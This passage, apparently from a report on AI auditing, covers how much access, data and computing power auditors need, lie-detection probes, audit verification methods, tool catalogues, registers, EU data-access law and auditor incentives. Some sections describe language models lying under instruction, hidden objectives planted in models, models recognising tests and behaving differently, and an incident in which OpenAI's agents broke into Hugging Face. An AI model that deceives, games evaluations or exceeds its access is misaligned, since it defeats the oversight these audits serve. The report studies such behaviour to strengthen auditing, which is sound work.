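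The argument rested on a review of earlier research. Much of this research used openly available models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and showed that white-box techniques work. Casper and colleagues did not run an experiment in which auditors with different levels of access examined the same system, so they could not say how much each level helps. They also acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of an open model and then trying the result on the closed one. This is evidence that gradients are valuable, but also that outsiders can sometimes use another model's gradients instead.

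Later experiments compared levels of access directly. In one, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered an objective that the organisers had hidden in it, while a team that could only send queries did not. In another, white-box lie detectors only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

### Trading access against data and computing power

A more systematic study, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026), includes both experiments in its background. It varied access, data and compute together in simulated audits to see how far one could replace another, and scored the audits with two measures.

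Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between an auditor's estimates and the true values:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimate − true value|

A lower mean absolute error (MAE) means the auditor's estimates are more accurate. If two systems have true gaps between groups of 0.10 and 0.20, and the auditor estimates 0.12 and 0.16, the errors are 0.02 and 0.04, and the MAE is their average, 0.03.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates two categories, such as lies and honest answers. The detector gives each answer a score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. The share of answers the detector classifies correctly also depends on how common lies are and on the score the auditor sets as the threshold for a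 lie, so an AUROC of 0.90 does not mean the detector is right 90 per cent of the time.

In the study, a probe stands in for the auditor. It receives whatever a real auditor would have, such as queries, answers and perhaps activations. The researchers train it on examples for which they know the truth, then test it on new ones. Goyal and colleagues varied the number of the audited model's layers the probe could access, the number of queries, and the probe's size, which is their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random settings, then drew contour lines joining combinations that performed equally well. If a line joins a combination of much access and few queries to one of little access and many queries, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

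The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, on synthetic data. The probe had between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Making the probe larger cut the mean absolute error by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving the larger probes more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the outputs already contain the information needed to calculate the gap. An auditor who wants to compare a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women should therefore ask for more results before asking for the weights.

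The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose a similar input that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. With predictions alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no doesn't reveal which input produced it. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The auditor therefore needed more than predictions for this task, but even with this additional access the average detector reached only about 0.69, which is not reliable.

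The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (weights) and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a dataset in which some models had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model got a statement wrong under those instructions but right without them. The table gives the average AUROC; the 0.73 is calculated from the reported gain.

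| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). The useful layer was the one closest to the output, and each additional layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts. However, the 0.02 gap between one layer and none is small, and scores varied more than that between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for missing layers.

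Even with the most data and full access, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on kinds they were not. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the scores were no better than chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie rather than lying. Extra transcripts usually made probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, and extra access did the same for some kinds of lie. An auditor does not know in advance how a model might deceive people, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a detector would perform.

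These figures are too narrow to use as general estimates of what an audit requires. Two of the tasks use tiny classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, and the third uses a single dataset. Every probe was trained on examples with known answers, which real auditors rarely have. A probe's size also doesn't reflect the computing power needed to run a huge model thousands of times. The study tests no access deeper than activations, so it does not cover the gradients and fine-tuning on which much of Casper and colleagues' case depends. None of its tasks involves searching for a rare failure, where those techniques should help most.

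Still, the first two tasks lead to opposite conclusions about access, for reasons that should hold in larger systems. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should set out the access, data and computing power an auditor needs for each purpose. If a law promised auditors only outputs, they would be unable to detect some kinds of cheating. But promising every auditor white-box access would start a dispute over something many fairness audits don't need.

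### Misleading evidence

More access helps only if the company supplies genuine evidence. The dishonest developer in the second task handed over real activations from the wrong input. A more determined cheat could forge the activations themselves. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a yes to a no, but did not test it.

A company could mislead an auditor by supplying a more cautious version of a model than the one the public uses, leaving a troublesome system off the list it provides, or sharing only its favourable test results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, and pick logs at random instead of accepting the company's selection. Auditors can also compare the computing power a company has used with the projects it has declared, since a large undisclosed model would use computing power that those projects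 don't account for. Protecting whistleblowers can help reveal what the records omit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count that against it, as existing auditing standards allow.

A company that knows the test in advance can prepare for it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* by doctoring training data so that a model trained on it in the normal way scored over 99 per cent on the auditor's examples but under 30 per cent on new examples of the same kind. Checking the training procedure would not have exposed the trick, because only the data had been altered. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not expose it either. The remedy is for the auditor to draw fresh test data after the company has committed to a final model. An auditor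 also can't safely reuse a test once the company has seen much of it.

Test results can be misleading even if nobody at the company intends it, because test questions may contain cues that real conversations lack, and a language model that detects them may behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has concluded that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model stated so often that it was being tested that the results were unreliable.

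Deeper access helps an auditor somewhat with this problem. The same study found that all the models it examined distinguish internally between tests and real use, in at least some layers. An auditor who can read activations may therefore be able to check for this signal, while one who sees only outputs will miss it unless the model mentions the test. But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so finding the signal does not prove that the results are wrong. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless evaluators specify which aspect of awareness they measured.

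### What companies and auditors want to keep secret

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an auditor with output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Activations and gradients reveal more, and in some experiments researchers have used such access to recover internal parameters. Someone who steals the weights gets a product that was very expensive to build and can try to remove its safeguards. Training data may include personal information. Auditors who work for several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

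Casper and colleagues reply that employees already know these secrets and that AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They argue that, with proper contracts and controls, auditors need not be a greater risk than staff. They also criticise Google for telling the European Union in 2021, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. The later results on fairness gaps lend Google's claim some support for that one purpose, but the results on manipulated answers are evidence that it does not always hold.

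Auditors also need to keep some test questions private. If they send these questions through a company's ordinary interface, the company can read them, and they may end up in a later model's training data, even by accident. Contracts and promises not to keep records reduce this risk, but the auditor has to trust the company to honour them.

### On-site work and controlled access

An old solution is to have auditors inspect sensitive material where it is kept. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", where a few people who take no part in commercial decisions examine sensitive files. An AI company could similarly give auditors a monitored computer in a secure research environment, where they can inspect the weights but cannot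 remove a copy.

On-site work has produced one public investigation of a serious AI incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Working on site protects a company's secrets, but the terms of the visit limit what an auditor can find out.

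A company can also offer remote access through a research interface. The auditor writes a test, and the company's servers run it on the real model and return only the results. Auditors can practise writing code for a system they cannot see by using a mock version with the same format but invented contents. Two non-profits, the research group EleutherAI and the privacy software developer OpenMined, used OpenMined's tools in this way to show that outsiders could run their own evaluations on an unpublished training dataset without seeing its sensitive contents.

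The hard part is deciding which results are safe to release. Some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights, but too strict a filter would block useful tests. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

### Confidential computing

With a research interface, the company's own servers still handle the auditor's questions. Confidential computing aims to protect both sides by running the test in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the company that owns the computer cannot read it.

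One party starts the enclave, usually on a cloud service. The chip then produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside the enclave, and both parties check it against the software they agreed to. The company uploads its model and the auditor uploads the questions, both encrypted. The test runs only after each side has approved the code. The enclave sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen and then shuts down. To read the data secretly, the cloud provider would normally have to collude with the chip's manufacturer or exploit a flaw in the chip or the software.

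A first pilot in 2024 tested the procedure with stand-ins for confidential material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes. The computation took little more than one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

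The first test with real secrets came in 2026, when Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller commercial model, into an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, tested it on unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium, about hazards such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of private questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

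The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about that guarantee. It acknowledges that some of Google's code remained proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint, so the company under test helped run the mechanism that was supposed to keep it out. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

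The pilot protected the evaluators' questions but did not give the evaluators deeper access to the model, which they still judged by its answers. In principle, an enclave could also run a probe on the model's activations and release only the score. Model size is another obstacle, because the pilot used a single graphics processor and the largest models need many working together. The encryption slows the processor by less than 5 per cent, and Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck.

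### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In an audit, the company first publishes a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that ties the company to one model without disclosing the weights. It then runs the model on the auditor's questions and attaches a proof that the answers came from that model. If the company swapped in another model or altered an answer, the proof would fail. Customers could later demand proofs against the same commitment to check that the company had not replaced the audited model.

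These proofs do not require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer, and anyone can check one in milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system needs almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. Proving is getting faster, however, and the paper also lists a system from the vendor Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion parameters. That is about twenty times faster per token than the 15-minute system, though the hardware and settings differ.

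Developers have applied the method to several kinds of audit. ZkAudit, an early system, can check a model's hidden training data for copyrighted material or a platform for censorship, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) reports that ZkAudit's proofs for one small image-recognition model cost $2,417. Proving the whole training process of a large language model would be prohibitively expensive, so *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only how the finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation it covers take 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check.

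zkLLMPoT requires the company to commit to its model before the auditor selects the text, a safeguard that many earlier designs lack. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models with cryptography and found six at least partly vulnerable to their doctored-data attack, in several cases because the designers planned to use public test data. The mathematics in those schemes was sound, but a valid proof shows only that a particular model gave particular answers. The auditor still has to choose questions that the company could not have prepared for.

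## What tools and shared infrastructure do auditors have, and what is missing?

Besides access and good test questions, an audit needs people to find out which systems are in use, collect and clean the data, run the tests, and get the results to those who can act on them. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued the tools for this work and asked 35 practitioners how useful the tools were.

### The tools available in 2023

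The researchers counted software, checklists, databases and guides as tools. They began in August 2022 with 148 tools from audit papers, news reports, official documents and their interviews. They sorted these into categories, then searched Google and the code-sharing site GitHub for more, concentrating on categories with few examples. By September 2023 they had 390 tools. Their 27 interviews covered 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms.

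They grouped the tools into seven stages of an audit:

| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems worth auditing and the harm they may do | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Standards | Choose principles and criteria | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use data or models through an interface the operator controls | 12 | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse |
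| Data collection | Gather evidence outside such interfaces | 42 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
| Performance analysis | Measure or explain a system's behaviour | 116 | Fairlearn, which calculates fairness measures |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 | Google's Facets |
| Advocacy | Press for changes | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The counts add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. Another tally in the same paper is slightly higher for most stages. In both tallies, about three quarters of the entries are for setting standards or analysing performance.

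Although there are many standards tools, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8 per cent of all standards tools include any code or data. Six help auditors set standards together with the people a system affects. The researchers found no tools designed for managing and cleaning audit data, although one government auditor said that making sense of tables and columns was 90 per cent of the job. They also found no registry of finished audit reports.

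About 78 per cent of the tools were free and open source, though a search of public listings favours such tools. For-profit companies had built three quarters of the transparency infrastructure but only 19 per cent of the data-collection tools, most of which came from non-profits, universities and governments. A company had therefore usually decided what auditors could see through an official interface.

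Many practitioners built their own tools. Some found that existing software could not handle the scale of their data, or that adapting it would take longer than starting again. Journalists needed a new scraper for almost every investigation and then had to keep repairing it. Owning their tools also gave auditors influence. One internal auditor explained that colleagues could not take their questions elsewhere because the auditor's team had built the only system for testing the algorithms. In an earlier survey of 152 auditors by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 62 per cent used existing tools but only 7 per cent followed a standardised framework for the whole audit, which suggests that part of the problem is fitting tools together.

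The study has limits. The researchers started with people they knew, held 22 of the 27 interviews in North America, and searched mainly in English. A count of tools also doesn't measure their value, since one reliable browser program may help auditors more than 75 statements of principle. Since 2023, software for testing language models has improved greatly, and European law has created a new way to get platform data, but the imbalance between stages has probably persisted. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites a 2025 finding that 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 per cent target the full system.

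### Registers of deployed systems

Outsiders cannot audit a system if they don't know it exists. An algorithm register is a public list of systems in use, with details such as their purpose and owner. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had counted 69 active repositories worldwide. Most are run by public bodies and cover the public sector, so they are little help in finding the hiring tools that private employers use.

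Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Some of the others may have no AI to report, but outsiders cannot tell this from the register. About 86 per cent of the systems serve government staff internally. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses.

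Register entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes. One entry describes software that checks identity documents "when certain criteria are met", but doesn't mention that a poor image or a new kind of fraud might defeat it. Das and colleagues studied the register rather than the systems, so they cannot say whether the training is missing or only undocumented. Either way, an auditor would have to request that information separately.

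Germany's federal register, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, opened in January 2025 with 46 working systems and had 115 by May 2026. Entry is voluntary. Peljto and colleagues turned a proposal for a better national register into a checklist and assessed the Marktplatz against it. The fields for data-protection impact assessments were empty, without explanation, for every system they analysed. The federal research ministry funds an older platform that lists 1,305 AI projects but publishes no risk classifications. This omission is less surprising because the platform exists mainly to promote research and industry.

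Dutch evidence in the same paper is more mixed. More than half of municipalities had registered nothing, only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental-rights assessment, and watchdogs found the information of limited use. But having to fill in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was, which helps the government more than an outside auditor.

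The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems that will include private providers, but it was not yet available when Peljto and colleagues did their study. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control, which are among those outsiders have most reason to examine, will go into a section closed to the public. Mandatory entry would fix only part of the problem with any register. Someone also has to check the entries, and public bodies should have to justify the fields they leave empty, as a survey of 34 European registers recommends.

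### Incident and flaw reports

Incident databases collect cases in which AI has caused harm, or nearly did. The best known, the AI Incident Database, belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs another that draws on news coverage. Both can help auditors decide what to audit, but Ojewale and colleagues note that such databases often rely on second-hand reports and may not explore causes. Auditors also can't calculate failure rates from them, because ten reports about one chatbot and two about another may only mean that the first has more users.

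A flaw report describes a fault that a tester has found, ideally before it hurts anyone. In 2021 Twitter used HackerOne's platform to offer rewards for finding bias in the algorithm that cropped its users' pictures. Most flaw reports still go to one company at a time, even though a prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may well defeat another's. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) therefore proposes a standard report form and a coordination centre that would alert every affected developer.

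In software security, the US-funded CVE programme gives each publicly known vulnerability one number that everybody can use. No scheme of comparable reach exists for faults such as bias in AI systems. Governments are beginning to collect reports about AI, but auditors may not have access to them. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but it exempts those reports from its public-records law.

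### Panels of data donors

Most data-donation projects recruit volunteers for one investigation and then stop. For example, the news organisation The Markup built its Citizen Browser from scratch. A standing panel would recruit people once and let many auditors apply to use the data.

Northeastern University in Boston has tried to build the National Internet Observatory with a $15.7 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. Volunteers install a browser extension or phone app that records parts of their online activity. Dutch universities have developed Port, a program for donating the personal files that platforms must give users under European data-protection law. Port processes the files on the volunteer's device, so volunteers can see what they would be sending before they decide whether to send it.

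Neither approach provides a suitable sample for every audit. If 2 per cent of a 2,000-person panel use a particular chatbot, the auditor has 40 people to study, far fewer than the 385 per group needed to distinguish selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent. Conversations with chatbots can also be far more private than a list of advertisements, and may contain information about people who never agreed to take part. A panel large enough to be useful needs permanent staff to recruit members, protect their data and repair the software whenever a platform changes.

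### Legal access under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online services, those that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Since 2023 the Article has let researchers ask platforms directly for public data, such as posts. It also lets "vetted" researchers request internal data, such as records of moderation decisions. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on coordinated political messaging, reports that the Commission adopted the procedure for internal data only in July 2025 and that the application portal opened that October.

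Applicants for internal data must belong to a research institution, be free of commercial interests, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. They may request only the data they need to study "systemic" risks, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the request, though the regulator in the applicant's country can give an opinion. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

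*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a failed application for TikTok data. The team wanted to study how paid political content had spread around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. They had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. More substantial failings included not justifying the data and time periods they had requested. They accept much of the blame, and now advise applicants to involve university lawyers, data-protection officers and security staff from the start.

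Other researchers were also left without data. National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that none had been approved, as Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Part of the difficulty is that researchers must specify data they have never seen. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller considered these superficial so far.

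Access to public data depends heavily on the platform. Bruns reports that X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, partly for obstructing researchers (discussed in Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

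Researchers who get approval may still receive incomplete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) cites earlier studies in which official research interfaces returned data that differed from what ordinary users see. Weller recommended combining Article 40 data with scraped and donated data, which would also let researchers check one source against another.

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed a journalist who expected little from the European rules and would have preferred legal protection for scraping. Nothing in the first year of vetted access suggests the journalist was wrong, though early applicants had little guidance and later ones may do better. In any case, journalists without a research post cannot apply for the internal data.

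### Test software and computing power

Test software is much better developed. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, released Inspect, a free program for evaluating language models. The auditor supplies a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the test and keeps a detailed log. The auditor can run the same test on another company's model by changing little more than the model's name. Inspect can also test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where mistakes do less damage. A companion collection contains more than a hundred ready-made tests.

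The British government funds Inspect's core development, and outside programmers contribute tests. Companies have also built on it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Petri, an open tool that uses one AI model to hold long conversations with another and a third to score the transcripts for worrying behaviour.

These programs usually test commercial models through the developer interface, so their results may not apply to the public chatbot. Testing a bank's loan system or an employer's hiring software takes more work, because the auditor has to connect to a product that Inspect's developers have never seen.

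Free software can be expensive to run. In 2025 Princeton researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs of agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Public computing programmes could support some of this work. The US National Science Foundation has offered researchers computing time through a pilot since 2024, and Britain and the EU have publicly funded AI supercomputers. But auditors have to compete with other users for computing time, and their applications may look less exciting than a plan to train a new model.

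Public computers also can't run a closed model unless its owner supplies a copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric, another project with National Science Foundation money, lets researchers examine the internal workings of large models, but only those with openly available weights. For closed models, auditors buy access or apply for free credits from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can then decide which research to support. A public fund that paid auditors' bills would remove that influence at fairly low cost, although a company could still close an auditor's account.

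### Reporting formats

Auditors also need a common way to record results. The two election tests of 2026 defined a failure differently, so comparing their headline figures would be misleading. A shared format could require every report to list the questions, the interface, the date, the number of repetitions and the definition of a failure.

Inspect already logs much of this information for the tests it runs. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers, has published a common data format for results from different programs. Another proposal, STREAM, sets out what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers. None of these formats covers a full audit, which may also rest on interviews and internal documents. The EU prescribes a report template for the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act.

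Once reports are published, readers have to find them. In December 2026 the news site Tech Policy Press opened a searchable library of the risk assessments and audits that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Users can connect an AI assistant to it and get passages with page references. The library partly fills the gap that Ojewale and colleagues found in 2023, but it covers only very large platforms under one law, and nobody has to add audits of other systems to it, such as hiring tools or hospital software.

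### Who should pay for shared infrastructure?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Open test software, registers and incident databases fit this description. Markets tend to supply too few public goods. Suppose a scraper costs $200,000 a year to maintain and would save each of 20 research groups $30,000. Together they would save $600,000, but no group has a reason to pay for the scraper alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. All the practitioners in Ojewale and colleagues' study agreed that auditors need shared infrastructure, and several wanted long-term funding for it.

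Computing time is different because no other auditor can use an hour that one has already used. The case for subsidising it is that some audits, such as tests of how chatbots answer voters' questions, benefit the public but have no customer willing to pay for them.

It is often easier to fund building a tool than maintaining it. Scrapers, for example, break when platforms redesign their pages. An abandoned tool can be worse than none if people still trust its results, and one practitioner suggested giving tools expiry dates. A permanent host helps, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open software, now hosts IBM's AI Fairness 360. Government funding does not guarantee permanence. In April 2025, the contract behind the CVE programme came within a day of lapsing before the US government extended it.

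Sharing can also spoil a test, because developers can train on public questions. This is a strong argument against publishing every question, but not against sharing the software that runs them. MLCommons, which supplied questions for the Gemini enclave pilot, keeps the prompts for its official safety test hidden. Maintaining the hidden questions and writing new ones adds to the cost. Google and Microsoft are also members of MLCommons, so the companies under test help to support the organisation that tests them.

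Auditors' dependence on the companies they audit is the hardest problem to solve with money alone. If Anthropic stopped maintaining Petri, others could copy the code and carry on. They could also inspect it for blind spots, though they would have to think of the harms its designers left out. But an auditor cannot copy a data interface that runs on a company's servers. In 2024 Meta shut CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow the spread of posts on Facebook. Reddit and Twitter had already begun charging for access that used to be free. Funders should therefore keep paying for scraping and data donation even where an official interface exists. Without an independent source, researchers would have no good way to notice what the official one leaves out.

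## What happens when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor?

Auditors who rely on companies for data often rely on them for income too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself gets 0. An auditor gets 3 if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. The paper puts most third-party audits of algorithms at grade 2, because a separate organisation does the work but the audited company pays for it.

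An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits chooses and pays it. Suppose two audit firms charge the same fee, but one passes nine clients in ten and the other passes six. A company with doubts about its own product will hire the more lenient firm. The stricter firm loses business, so auditors can profit from a reputation for leniency even if nobody offers a bribe. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that car owners tend not to return to emissions-testing stations that fail their vehicles. They report similar patterns among credit-rating agencies, supply-chain inspectors and accountants.

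A clean report can be wrong for other reasons. An incompetent auditor misses faults no matter who pays. A competent and honest one can answer every question in its contract truthfully and still tell the public little, because the contract may leave out the main problem. When the hiring-software company Pymetrics commissioned an audit, it helped frame the auditors' questions. Its competitor HireVue controlled the scope of its own audit, handled the publicity, and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results.

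To find out whether the incentive itself distorts results, researchers have to change it while keeping the auditors and their task much the same. Four economists did this with audits of factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and reports to the state regulator. Under the court's safeguards, auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same plant more than three years running, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

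Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested an alternative. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved them to a new system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor that it had to use. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

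Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

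Towards the end, the colleges made the same checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum, and the 5-point figure is calculated from the published effects.

| | Old system | New system |
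|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for dust, while repeat checks by the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings, unlike those from the colleges, clustered just below the limit, so the auditors probably invented many of them. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

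Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where they had the new incentives. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is the best evidence that the old system's main problem was incentives rather than a lack of skill.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The difference also depends on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11.

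The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator was willing to punish the worst offenders. When it found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to disconnect the plant's utilities. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, the share was below 10 per cent.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported markedly higher pollution once they were paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped, but that comparison was not randomized. The economists also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor can take higher pay and still invent the readings if nobody checks them. If plants can still choose their auditors, lenient auditors will continue to win business despite the checks.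 And an assigned auditor won't measure anything if the fee doesn't cover the cost of laboratory work. A law that only set up a central fund could not count on the Gujarat results.

### How much applies to AI?

The conflict of interest is the same when an AI company hires its auditor, but the remedy is harder to copy. A chimney reading has a true value that a second team can measure. Parts of an AI audit can also be checked this way. A second team can recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates from the same records, or rerun a set of test questions if the company has kept the same version of the model. But much of a broader audit is judgement. If two auditors disagree about whether a developer's safeguards against misuse are adequate, no measurement can settle who is right, so a regulator can't easily dock an auditor's pay for being wrong.

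An overseer can sometimes create a case with a known answer to test an auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An overseer could similarly plant a fault in an AI model and assign an auditor to examine it, much as the organisers of the hidden-objective experiment did. This would test skill as well as honesty, but only for the kinds of fault the overseer thought to plant.

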